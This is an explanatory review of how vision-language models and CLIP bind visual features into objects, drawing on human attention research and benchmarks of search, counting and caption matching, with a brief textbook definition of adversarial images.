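# How vision-language models bind visual features into objects, and how that binding holds up against adversarial images

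## What binding is and how a vision-language model sees an image

Binding is the representation of which visual features belong to the same object, for example that a particular red goes with a particular square on the left of the picture. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied how people do this since the late 1970s, and they call it the binding problem. The problem also arises for vision-language models (VLMs), programs that take images and text together and reply in text, because they sometimes report the right colours and shapes in the wrong pairs. VLMs are better known for another weakness, which is that someone can make them misread an image by deliberately altering it, often too slightly for a person to notice. Both weaknesses are well established, but it is much less clear whether they are related. The answer depends on what exactly binding is and where in a model it could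 fail.

### Two scenes with the same features

A scene with a red square beside a blue circle and a scene with a blue square beside a red circle have the same list of features: red, blue, square, circle. The lists stay identical even if they include positions. If the square is on the left in both scenes, both lists gain "left" and "right", but neither records which colour is on the left.

A little arithmetic makes the loss exact. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). Write an object as its colour followed by its shape, so that a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0). Now represent a scene by adding up its objects:

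- red square + blue circle = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- blue square + red circle = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

The totals agree because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so adding the features preserves the count of each colour and shape but loses which colour went with which shape. No later stage can recover the pairing from (1, 1, 1, 1), because its input is the same in both cases.

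Suppose instead that each object's colour and shape are multiplied before the objects are added. The outer product of two vectors is the grid of numbers that results from multiplying every entry of the first by every entry of the second. For a red square, the only 1 in the grid falls where the red row meets the square column. Adding the grids for the two objects in each scene gives two different matrices:

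| | First scene: square | First scene: circle | Second scene: square | Second scene: circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) state the point generally in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. Their *feature code* is a string of ones and zeros that records which features are present in a scene, and their *object code* does the same for objects. They define binding as specifying the object code. The object code always determines the feature code, but the reverse isn't always true. For example, two colours and two shapes allow four possible objects, and seven different sets of those objects contain all four features. Even if the scene is known to hold exactly two objects, two of those sets remain possible.

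### Compositional and conjunctive codes

The first scheme above is a *compositional code*, which reuses the same "red" for every red object. The second, with these simple vectors, is a *conjunctive code*, which has a separate pattern for each combination, such as "red square". Both codes have drawbacks.

A conjunctive code keeps objects distinct, but the number of entries it needs grows quickly as features are added. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 entries in a conjunctive code and 20 in a compositional one. Adding ten sizes raises these numbers to 1,000 and 30. A conjunctive code can also limit how far learning generalises. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that whatever a system with a compositional code learns about red triangles carries over to other red objects. If "red triangle" and "red circle" have nothing in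 common inside the system, nothing carries over. A compositional code needs fewer entries but is open to interference, because two objects shown at once draw on the same set of features and something else has to record which features belong to which object.

Campbell and colleagues argue from this trade-off that VLMs have compositional codes. Their evidence is that VLMs make *binding errors*, assigning a feature present in the scene to the wrong object, which a purely conjunctive code would not allow. This inference depends on correctly identifying binding errors, because a model that cannot make out a small shape and guesses will also sometimes name a wrong colour.

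A more direct test compares patterns inside the model. In the compositional code above, a red square and a red circle share one entry of two, while in the conjunctive code they share none. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) gave the open model Qwen2.5-VL images of single coloured shapes and measured how similar its internal vectors were for every pair of combinations. The table of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the ideal compositional table and at 0.63 with the ideal conjunctive one. The 0.63 partly reflects a resemblance between the two ideal tables, since both make each combination most similar to itself. The comparison favours a compositional code, but because each image contained only one object, it cannot show what the model does when two objects compete.

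There are also codes between these two. If the vectors for red and orange overlap, so do the outer products for a red square and an orange square, which restores some of the lost generalisation. Such products, known as tensor products, are one proposal for how a network might encode objects, and separate "slots" for each object are another. Huang and colleagues' definition allows either, since it requires only that the information about objects is present. Real networks also store more features than they have dimensions, so even unrelated features overlap (*superposition*).

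### How people bind features

Human vision seems to use shared features and to need extra time to bind them. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that people register features such as colour and orientation early, automatically and across the whole visual field at once. Joining features into objects comes later and needs focused attention, which moves from one location to the next. Features that fall within the same fixation of attention become one object.

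Their main evidence came from visual search. Six people looked for a target on cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters, where the distractors were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition the target was a green T, which shares its shape with half the distractors and its colour with the other half. In the other it was any blue letter or any S, so a single feature was enough to identify it. When the target was present, each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the search for the green T and only 3.1 milliseconds to the search for the blue letter or the S. When the green T was absent, each extra letter added 67.1 milliseconds, roughly double. One would expect that ratio if people check letters one at a time and stop at the target, since on average they stop halfway. The green T took no longer to find than the other targets when it was the only letter on the card, so the difficulty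 arose only when there were other letters to confuse it with.

Treisman and Gelade tested whether practice could give people a "green T" detector, which would amount to a conjunctive code for that one combination. Two volunteers continued for 1,664 trials. They got faster for about seven blocks and then levelled off, but their search times still rose linearly with the number of letters. The sample was small, and Treisman and Gelade allowed that longer practice might succeed. They also checked whether the linear rise was only a sign of a hard task. Searching for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones was slower than searching for the green T, but when the ellipse was present, search times did not rise steadily with each added item.

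The theory predicts that when attention cannot reach each object in turn, people will see *illusory conjunctions*, which are real features in the wrong combinations. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, give the example of a viewer who might mistake a red rose with green leaves in a gray vase for a green rose with gray leaves in a red vase. Laboratory experiments use displays similar to the two scenes above. According to *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, observers who see a brief flash of blue As and red Bs quite often report a blue B or a red A, and do so more often than they report a colour or letter that was never shown.

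Swapped features are evidence of a binding failure only if they occur more often than guessing would produce. *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes how one of Treisman and Schmidt's experiments tested for this. Four coloured shapes appeared briefly between two black digits. Participants had to report the digits first and then describe whichever shape a marker had picked out. A feature taken from another shape counted as a conjunction error, and a feature found nowhere in the display counted as a feature error. Only the excess of conjunction errors over feature errors counted as illusory conjunctions. The baseline depends on the design. Henderson and McClelland's own experiments used four possible colours and showed two coloured letters at a time, so a person guessing blindly would name the other letter's colour a quarter of the time and an absent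 colour half the time. Swaps therefore had to exceed half the number of absent-colour errors to count as evidence of illusory conjunctions. Counts of a VLM's colour errors also need to be corrected for guessing in this way.

People do make binding errors, but the theory that attention binds features together is contested. Treisman and Schmidt found that illusory conjunctions disappeared when participants no longer had to report the digits, and concluded that divided attention was the cause. But a later paper, *Illusory conjunctions: Does inattention really matter?*, lists three other things that had changed at the same time: how long the display lasted, how certain people were about where to look, and how soon they could answer. Henderson and McClelland add that many reported cases involve objects close together, where neighbouring shapes interfere with each other (*crowding*). The original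 theory requires swaps to depend on whether both letters lie inside the attended region. In their experiments with objects further apart, this hardly mattered, and swaps depended instead on where the target letter lay relative to the nearest digit.

Binding errors are hard to notice outside the laboratory. Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019), in *The eye that binds*, recall Treisman and Schmidt's reasoning that knowing grass is green and the sky is blue may keep people from mixing up those colours. Treisman and Schmidt also reasoned that where features are interchangeable, as with cars and their colours, a second look corrects the mistake before anyone notices it. Prior knowledge can also help a VLM, which can often get a banana's colour right from knowledge of bananas alone. Tests of binding therefore tend to use coloured shapes, where such knowledge doesn't help.

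### One image on its way through a VLM

Campbell and colleagues compare the failures of VLMs on crowded scenes to those of human vision under time pressure. The comparison is about behaviour, since a VLM works quite differently inside, and even the word "attention" means something different when applied to a VLM.

LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM released in 2023, is a convenient example because its parts are simple. It divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. Each patch is 14 by 14 pixels and holds 588 numbers, three colour values per pixel. The *image encoder*, a vision transformer, turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds a vector for the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector using information from the others. The resulting vector for each patch is called its *patch token*.

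Patches need to exchange information because a single patch can show that an object is red but not that it is square. A red square may cover forty patches, most of them plain red, and the encoder has to combine several of them to establish that they form a square. Location helps with binding, since the red and the corners occur in the same place, but the encoder still has to bring the colour and shape together without picking up those of a neighbouring object.

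Many encoders also have a *summary token*, often labelled CLS, which is a vector that belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. If it were a plain average of patch tokens, and each patch token were just a sum of features, it would be the same for both scenes, as in the first calculation above. Actual summary tokens come from many layers that do more than add, so they can carry some information about pairs, though how much has to be measured.

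LLaVA-1.5 discards the summary token and passes on the 576 patch tokens. A small network, the *projector*, converts each of them from 1,024 numbers to the length the language model uses (4,096 in the smaller version). Other VLMs reduce the number of tokens at this step. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, merges each block of four neighbouring tokens into one. The converted tokens enter the language model in the same sequence as the tokens of the user's question, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. A binding error could therefore start in the encoder, if features of different objects get mixed up in the tokens, or in the language model, if it uses information from the wrong tokens.

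Tokens exchange information through *attention* in both the encoder and the language model. The model computes three vectors from each token. The *query* represents the information to look for, the *key* is what queries are matched against, and the *value* is the information the token passes on. To update a token, the model multiplies its query with the key of each token it can attend to, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each pair. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$ and sum to one. The token then receives the weighted average of the values.

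Suppose a model is asked where the red square is in an image of a red square, a red circle and a blue triangle. Each object's key scores one point for every feature it shares with the query, so the scores are 2, 1 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two thirds of the answer comes from the right object, but the red circle contributes almost three times as much as the triangle because it shares a feature with the target. Doubling all the scores raises the first weight to 0.87, so a model can learn to be more selective, but the other objects always keep some weight. This example is simplified to one token per object and one round of attention, but Haputhanthri and colleagues found that attention in Qwen2.5-VL goes mainly to those distractors that share a feature with the target.

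### How CLIP differs

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, supplied the image encoder for LLaVA-1.5 and many other VLMs. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which reduces its whole input to a single vector. Its only output is a measure of how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, so it cannot answer questions on its own. CLIP is trained on batches of images with their captions. Training adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector is closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch.

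This difference matters for binding because a VLM can use individual patch tokens when it processes a question, while CLIP has to encode everything a caption might mention in one image vector beforehand. If CLIP's image and text vectors were both sums of features, the caption "a red square and a blue circle" would be (1, 1, 1, 1). An image of that scene and an image of a blue square and a red circle would have the same vector, so the caption would fit both equally. CLIP's failure to match captions to scenes therefore does not by itself show that its patch tokens fail to bind features, or that a VLM using them would fail.

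### Hallucinations and adversarial images

A *hallucination* is output that describes the image incorrectly. Researchers commonly distinguish three kinds. An object hallucination adds an object that isn't in the image, such as a triangle in the scene with the red square and the blue circle. An attribute hallucination gives an object in the image a wrong property. A relation hallucination misstates how objects are related, such as by placing the circle to the left of the square when it is on the right.

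Binding errors overlap with these kinds of hallucination but do not correspond exactly to any of them. If a model calls the red square blue, that is an attribute hallucination. It may also be a binding error, because the model may have given the square the blue circle's colour. If the model calls the square green, that is also an attribute hallucination, but the colour cannot have come from another object because none is green. Counts of attribute hallucinations that do not separate these two cases therefore provide little information about binding.

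An *adversarial image* is an image altered on purpose to make a model misread it. The *perturbation budget* is the largest pixel change the attack may make. A common choice is 8/255, which lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which small change to each pixel pushes the output furthest in the desired direction. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker makes the image with one model and tries it on another, which is the usual way to attack commercial systems whose weights are secret.

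If an attacker alters an image's pixels so that a VLM calls a red square blue, the change may have affected how the encoder registers the colour itself. That could happen just as well in an image with a single object, where there is no other object whose colour the model could mix up with the square's. The error alone therefore doesn't show that weak binding let the attack succeed.

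## Behavioural tests on scenes with shared features

Behavioural tests of binding use only a model's answers. The experimenter changes which features the objects in an image share and checks how often the model gets the scene wrong. In 2024, Campbell and colleagues gave GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet four tasks that became a template for later tests. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but researchers still use the tasks and disagree about what the results mean.

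### Searching for one feature or two

The search task follows Treisman and Gelade's experiment with coloured letters. Each image contained 4 to 50 distractors, and half the images also contained a target. In the *disjunctive* condition, one feature was enough to find the target, as with a green circle among red circles. In the *conjunctive* condition, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so its colour and its shape both occurred elsewhere in the image. A 3D version used rendered spheres and cubes. Each condition had 1,000 images in each format.

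All four models got every disjunctive image right, however many distractors there were. On conjunctive images, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as the number of objects grew. The number of objects alone can't explain these errors, because images with 50 distractors were equally full in both conditions, and the models made mistakes only on the conjunctive ones.

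Poor shape recognition could also have caused the drop. The disjunctive question for the flat images was whether anything in them was green, which a model can answer without recognising a single shape, while the conjunctive question also required telling an L from a T. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, included a condition that tested shape alone. They asked three lightweight Google models, answering without step-by-step reasoning, whether an image of 4 to 256 items contained a solid yellow square. They also showed the images to 1,250 people. When every distractor was a yellow circle, the models made few errors. When the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares, errors rose with the number of items. The models could evidently tell squares from circles, but they had trouble when the answer depended on shape and colour together.

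Across the 18 combinations of search condition and format (flat or 3D), the models' error rates correlated at 0.82 with people's. The exception was a condition that added blue circles to the yellow circles and blue squares. This made the search harder for the models but easier for people, probably because people could ignore everything blue and check only the yellow items.

### Feature triplets

Campbell and colleagues varied the overlap between objects more finely in their scene-description task. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in an image of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 rendered ones. The researchers measured overlap by counting *feature triplets*, sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. Their example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, where the first two share a colour and the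 last two share a shape. A model that detects all these features but attaches yellow to the wrong object will report a yellow X, which is not in the image.

If no two objects are identical, every triplet has a middle object that shares its colour with one of the others and its shape with the remaining one. Each object contributes the number of others with its colour multiplied by the number of others with its shape, and the sum of these products is the number of triplets in the scene. In the example, the green triangle contributes 1 × 1 and the other two objects contribute nothing, so there is one triplet. Adding a red triangle raises the green triangle's product to 1 × 2. Two scenes with the same number of objects can therefore have very different numbers of triplets.

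Errors rose with the number of triplets in both flat and rendered scenes. The same happened when Campbell and colleagues reversed the task and asked text-to-image models to draw scenes from a description. Errors also rose with the number of objects, but the number of triplets had a separate effect.

This result suggests that the models keep most pairings of colour and shape but confuse objects that resemble each other. A model that registered every colour and shape in the example but none of the pairings would have to guess between two scenes, the true one and one with a yellow X and two green triangles, and would be right half the time. With three objects of three different colours and three different shapes, it would have to guess among six scenes and would be right one time in six. Such a model would therefore do worse on scenes with few shared features, which is the opposite of what happened.

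Campbell and colleagues scored each description by counting the edits needed to turn the model's list into the correct one. This score does not separate illusory conjunctions from guesses the way studies of human vision do. If a scene contains yellow but no purple, wrongly reporting a yellow X counts the same as reporting a purple X. Skipped objects count as errors too. Scenes with many triplets also contain fewer different colours and shapes, so their objects look more alike. A model that tends to leave out near-duplicates would do worse on these scenes even without swapping any features.

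### Counting and analogies

In the counting task, images contained 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high up to about five objects, close to the number people can take in at a glance, and dropped sharply from six onwards. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were alike. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects, whose representations overlap more.

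Counting is weaker evidence about binding than search is. If every object is a red square, a wrong count cannot come from swapping colours or shapes between objects, so the model must have failed to keep the objects apart by location. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) treats counting as a binding task because a model has to identify every instance, so the number of bindings grows with the number of objects. But the effect of variety may have a simpler explanation in the prompt, which included an instruction to describe each object before giving the total. When the objects differ, a model can use its descriptions to check whether it has already listed, say, the purple star, but it cannot do this with a list of identical red squares.

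Variety does not always help either. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reports that models count badly when an image mixes several types of object, and suggests that the problem is worse when the types look alike. Perhaps variety helps when a model counts everything in the image but hurts when it has to keep the types apart.

The last of the four tasks was a visual analogy. The model saw a source pair of objects and two target pairs, and had to choose the target pair whose objects were related in the same way as the source pair, for example by having the same shape but different colours. The 200 problems appeared either as one image containing all three pairs or as three images with one pair each. If the difficulty lies in having many objects in one image, splitting the image should help. Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to list the colour and shape of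 all six objects.

| Model | Analogy, one image | Analogy, three images | All features, one image | All features, three images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 91% | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4V's results fit the prediction well, since splitting the image removed its mistakes in listing features and nearly all of its mistakes in the analogy. Gemini's results do not fit, because it listed every feature correctly in both formats and still scored close to 50% on the analogy, which is what guessing between two pairs would give. Misbinding therefore cannot explain its failure at the analogy. Gemini and GPT-4o also did worse when asked for one feature of one object, such as the left object of the source pair, than when asked to list everything. With a single image,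 they scored 81% and 86% when asked for one feature. This looks like trouble finding an object from a description of its position. Splitting the image also makes the object easier to find and removes neighbouring objects, so the improvement is not specific to binding.

### Why shared codes might limit capacity

Campbell and colleagues infer a compositional code from binding errors, but the errors rule out little beyond a perfectly conjunctive code. If the patterns for "red square" and "red circle" overlap even partly, a noisy system can confuse them. The errors show that the objects' representations overlap, but other evidence is needed to show that this is because the model reuses a single representation of "red".

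The argument draws on a theory by Frankland, Webb and Cohen (2021), who attributed limits on capacity to the use of codes that generalise and called this the "curse of compositionality". Attaching a location to each object does not fully prevent interference. As *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) explains, the code for a blue object at the upper left still overlaps with the code for one at the lower right, because both contain "blue". On this view, the same trade-off between generalisation and capacity accounts for the limits of human working memory and of counting at a glance.

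*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando et al., 2025) works out the trade-off for a deliberately simple system. Each item is a point in a space, such as a circle of hues. The system registers two items as similar if they lie within a distance ε of each other, and registers no similarity otherwise. Let *b* be the share of the space within ε of an item, assumed to be the same for every item.

In the identification test, the system sees two items, then sees one of them again and has to say which it was. The other item also lies within ε with probability *b*, and then the system has to guess. Its chance of being right is

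$$p_I = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}b.$$

In the generalisation test, the system sees two items and then a new one, and has to say which of the two is closer to it. It can tell only if exactly one of them lies within ε, which has probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). Otherwise it guesses, so

$$p_S = \tfrac{1}{2} + b(1-b).$$

When *b* is close to zero, identification is nearly perfect and generalisation is at chance. Generalisation is best at *b* = ½, where both probabilities are 0.75. A system that learns to generalise as well as possible therefore gives up a quarter of its identifications even with two items. With *n* items, the chance of identifying the right one becomes

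$$p_I^{(n)} = \frac{1-(1-b)^n}{nb}.$$

At *b* = ½, this is 0.39 for five items and 0.20 for ten. At *b* = 0.1, it is still 0.65 for ten items. In both cases, it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for large *n*.

The formula gives a reason to expect that a system that generalises well will struggle with many objects, but it does not predict the errors that define the binding problem. Nurisso and colleagues state that their model assumes non-compositional representations. Each item is a single point, with no separate colour and shape to exchange, so the system can confuse whole items but cannot produce a yellow X. In their VLM test, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL had to identify which of four black shapes in the corners of an image was closest to a red cross, and accuracy fell when the cross was too far away. This supports the assumption that similarity fades out at some distance, but it doesn't test the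 1/*n* law because the number of shapes never changed.

### Crowding and resolution

A simpler explanation for errors on full scenes is that VLMs have poor visual perception. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a benchmark of seven tasks that people find trivial, such as saying whether two circles overlap or counting the places where two lines cross. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58% accuracy, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring highest at 78%.

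Most of these tasks involve no choice between competing colours and shapes. The circled-letter task is the closest to binding, because the model has to say which letter of a word has a red oval around it. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes this as associating a container with a letter. The four models were right 79% of the time, and when they were wrong they often named a neighbouring letter. Spacing the letters out improved every model tested, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 95% with three extra spaces between letters. Separating the overlapping circles in the counting task also raised both Claude models to at least 96%. Image size made little difference on most tasks.

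Crowding causes errors, and objects are closer together in fuller scenes. But crowding alone cannot explain the difference between search conditions, because the distractors were just as dense when a single feature was enough to find the target. Crowding might still impair conjunction search more than single-feature search, as it may in people. Nobody has separated the two effects by holding the number of objects fixed and varying only the gaps between objects that share features.

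Some BlindTest errors have nothing to do with crowding or binding. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a group of more than five overlapping circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspect it was relying on the Olympic logo.

The word "blind" in their title is also too strong for their findings. They trained small classifiers on the image encoders of two open VLMs, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5, and the classifiers solved the overlapping-circles and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. So the encoders had captured the information, but the full models failed to use it. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, build on this finding. They propose that VLMs cannot work through an image step by step, and report that models do worst on tasks where people take longest.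 This explanation is compatible with Campbell and colleagues' account, because in Treisman and Gelade's theory people bind features by attending to one location after another. It is broader because it also covers tasks with no features to mix up, such as following a line across a map.

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested the effect of resolution more directly on two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models looked for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Wick blurred the images in steps by shrinking and then enlarging them, until each letter was a smear a few pixels wide. Both models found the target at every level of blur. GPT-5.5 used at least as many reasoning tokens on the sharp originals as on the mildly blurred versions, so making out small letters is not the main source of its effort on an ordinary conjunctive search. Claude used too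 few tokens for the same comparison. Since both models rarely fail at this search, the test provides little evidence about weaker models that fail more often.

### Which way the errors go

In a yes-or-no search with a target in half the images, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Low accuracy can therefore come from misbinding or from a default answer, and only the direction of the errors distinguishes them. If the target is a yellow square and an image contains only yellow circles and blue squares, a model that registers the features without their pairing should wrongly report the target, because yellow and square are both present. Misbinding is a poor explanation if the model misses targets that are present.

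Zhang and colleagues found both false reports and misses. With 256 items and these two kinds of distractor, their models wrongly reported a yellow square in more than half of the images without one but missed it in at most 9% of the images that had one, as misbinding predicts. When some distractors were textured yellow cubes in a 3D scene, the same models missed up to 79% of the targets and almost never reported an absent one. They also missed about half the targets in the largest displays of textured yellow squares, where material alone set the target apart and the models didn't need to combine features. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models default to "present" or "absent" when a scene becomes too complex. That explains the misses better than misbinding does, and it may also explain some of the false reports.

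Wick's weaker models made the opposite error, answering "no" to almost everything. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and OpenAI's o4-mini 54%, and nearly all their errors were failures to report a red T that was there. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) also reports that simpler models often default to "false". Campbell and colleagues gave one combined accuracy figure for images with and without a target, so we can't tell from their search results which kind of error the 2024 models made.

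*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem in another way, by dropping the yes-or-no question. Every image contained a target, and the models had to say which quarter of the image it was in. They looked for a 2 among 5s, or the reverse, with up to 99 distractors. GPT-4o found a digit with a unique colour 85% of the time, regardless of the number of distractors. Its accuracy fell with more distractors when it had to combine colour and shape to identify the target, so the effect does not depend on yes-or-no answers. However, accuracy fell about as steeply when all the digits had the same colour and the model only had to tell 2s from 5s, so having to combine colour with shape made little difference to the decline. Burden and colleagues count the same-colour task as a conjunction too, because the two digits have the same strokes in different arrangements.

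Long structured answers, like the object lists in the scene-description task, might themselves cause errors. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested this by asking models how many blocks of each colour an object contained, either for all colours at once or for one colour at a time. Asking about one colour at a time raised average accuracy for colours present in the object only slightly, from 32.5% to 33.2%, so the complexity of the answer was not the main obstacle in that task.

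### Models of 2025 and 2026

The weakness that Campbell and colleagues found in visual search has largely disappeared from the strongest models, at least on simple displays. In Wick's search with 32 letters, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each got 49 of 50 images right (98%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, scored 90% when it answered directly and 98% when it could reason first. Every model scored 100% when colour alone identified the target.

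The two kinds of search still differ in how much reasoning GPT-5.5 uses. When the target was present, it used about five extra reasoning tokens per added letter on conjunctive search and almost none on search for a unique colour. People also need extra time per item on conjunctive search, but their time rises faster when the target is absent, while GPT-5.5's effort rose faster when it was present. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly answered without visible reasoning. Its accuracy held up in this search but not in another. When asked whether any bar was tilted in displays of vertical bars, it was right on 51 of 100 images and reported a nonexistent tilted bar on the rest. That mistake involves a single feature, so it isn't a binding error. Wick tested only 25 images for each combination of conditions, all of them plain letters or bars, so small differences between the models mean little.

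Counting has improved much less evenly. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine recent models on plain black dots and on photographs. They defined a model's counting range as the largest number of dots up to which its smoothed accuracy stays at 80% or more. These are the scores for direct answers:

| Model | Counting range (dots) | Photographs of 2–10 objects | Photographs of 8–80 objects |
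|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 71% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 66% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 59% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74% | 22% |

Two models far exceed the old limit of about five objects, while others released around the same time remain close to it. A fixed limit shared by all VLMs would not produce such a spread. The limits for some models are uncertain, and Grok 4.20's could be anywhere from 3 to 20 objects.

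Reasoning at length and using image tools help some models and hurt others. Instructions to think step by step raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score on the dots from 36% to 58% but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 52% to 22%. Jia and colleagues also let the models place numbered tags on objects. Tags helped four of the nine models on the photographs with few objects, but the gain was statistically clear for only one. GPT-5 mini's score on the dots fell from 48% to 18% when it used tags, and it left 79% of objects untagged across the dots and the fuller photographs. Earlier reasoning models showed no general benefit either. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking scored 71.6% on BlindTest, against 72.8% for the ordinary version, and *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) reports no consistent gain from reasoning in two small open models.

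Counting many black dots correctly does not prove that a model binds features well, because the dots have no differing colours to mix up. The colour-counting test in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* comes closer to testing binding, since a model has to match each block to its colour. The best VLM got every colour's count right for only 7.2% of the objects, compared with 93.3% for people. That score does not measure misbinding alone, because the 3D presentation and the requirement that every count be correct also lower it. The triplet task would be more informative, but no published study seems to have repeated it on models as strong as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. It is therefore unknown whether these models, which can find one red T, can also describe a dozen objects that share colours and shapes.

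## Caption matching in CLIP and what its embeddings still contain

Because CLIP cannot answer questions, researchers test its binding by *caption matching*. They give it an image of, say, an orange square and a blue triangle, and two captions: "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle". CLIP's choice is the caption whose vector is closer in direction to the image's vector, as measured by cosine similarity. A model that encodes the colors and shapes but not which color goes with which shape will be right half the time.

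CLIP does hardly better than that. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on three sets of computer-generated images. It chose the right caption 56% of the time on CLEVR scenes, which show cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. On the other two sets, which show coloured or textured animals, it scored 51% and 50%.

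### How the test developed

Lewis and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, which first appeared in 2022. They compared images of two objects with captions that named only one. For an image of a yellow sphere and a red cube, the choices might include the correct caption "yellow sphere" and the incorrect "yellow cube". Koishigarina and colleagues object that CLIP learned to prefer the caption that best covers the whole image, so it might choose "yellow cube" because that mentions something from both objects. Captions that describe both objects avoid this problem.

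*Winoground* (2022), a benchmark by Thrush and colleagues, extended the test beyond simple shapes. It has 400 sets, each with two images and two captions (*Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, 2023). The two captions use the same words in a different order. A model earns the text score on a set if it picks the right caption for both images, the image score if it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score if it does both. Random guessing earns these scores 25%, 25% and 17% of the time, respectively.

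On the sets whose images come from the same series of photographs, CLIP's text, image and group scores were 9%, 0% and 0%, while people scored 96%, 91% and 91%. On the sets with symbolic images, CLIP scored 39%, 4% and 4%. These subsets are small (the percentages imply 23 and 28 sets), but the image scores are far below chance. A model that ignores word order would produce this pattern. If two captions have almost the same vector, the same image lies closer to both, so the model picks that image for both captions, gets one wrong and fails the set.

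However, Winoground also tests abilities other than binding. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual or nearly ungrammatical text. People had a group score of only 41% on the sets that depend on pragmatics.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) popularised the phrase "bag of words" for this behaviour, in which a model treats a caption as an unordered collection of words. Their benchmark, ARO, rearranges the attributes, relations or word order in captions of ordinary photographs. Koishigarina and colleagues measured CLIP at 63% on both attributes and relations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues explained the behaviour by the fact that CLIP's training doesn't require word order. Knowing which words apply is usually enough to pick an image's caption out of a batch, because the other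 captions rarely contain the same words.

Automatically rearranging a caption can produce nonsense, which a program could reject without using the photograph. For example, shuffling the words of "a man with a red helmet on a small moped on a dirt road" can give "a dirt with a small road on a red moped on a helmet man". Hsieh and colleagues built the benchmark SugarCrepe in 2023 to avoid this problem. They had ChatGPT write the false captions, then filtered out nonsensical and clumsy text (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*). CLIP still scored only 62% on SugarCrepe's swaps. Captions about coloured cubes and spheres never had this problem, since a blue cube is as plausible as a red one.

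### Reading the pairs from one vector at a time

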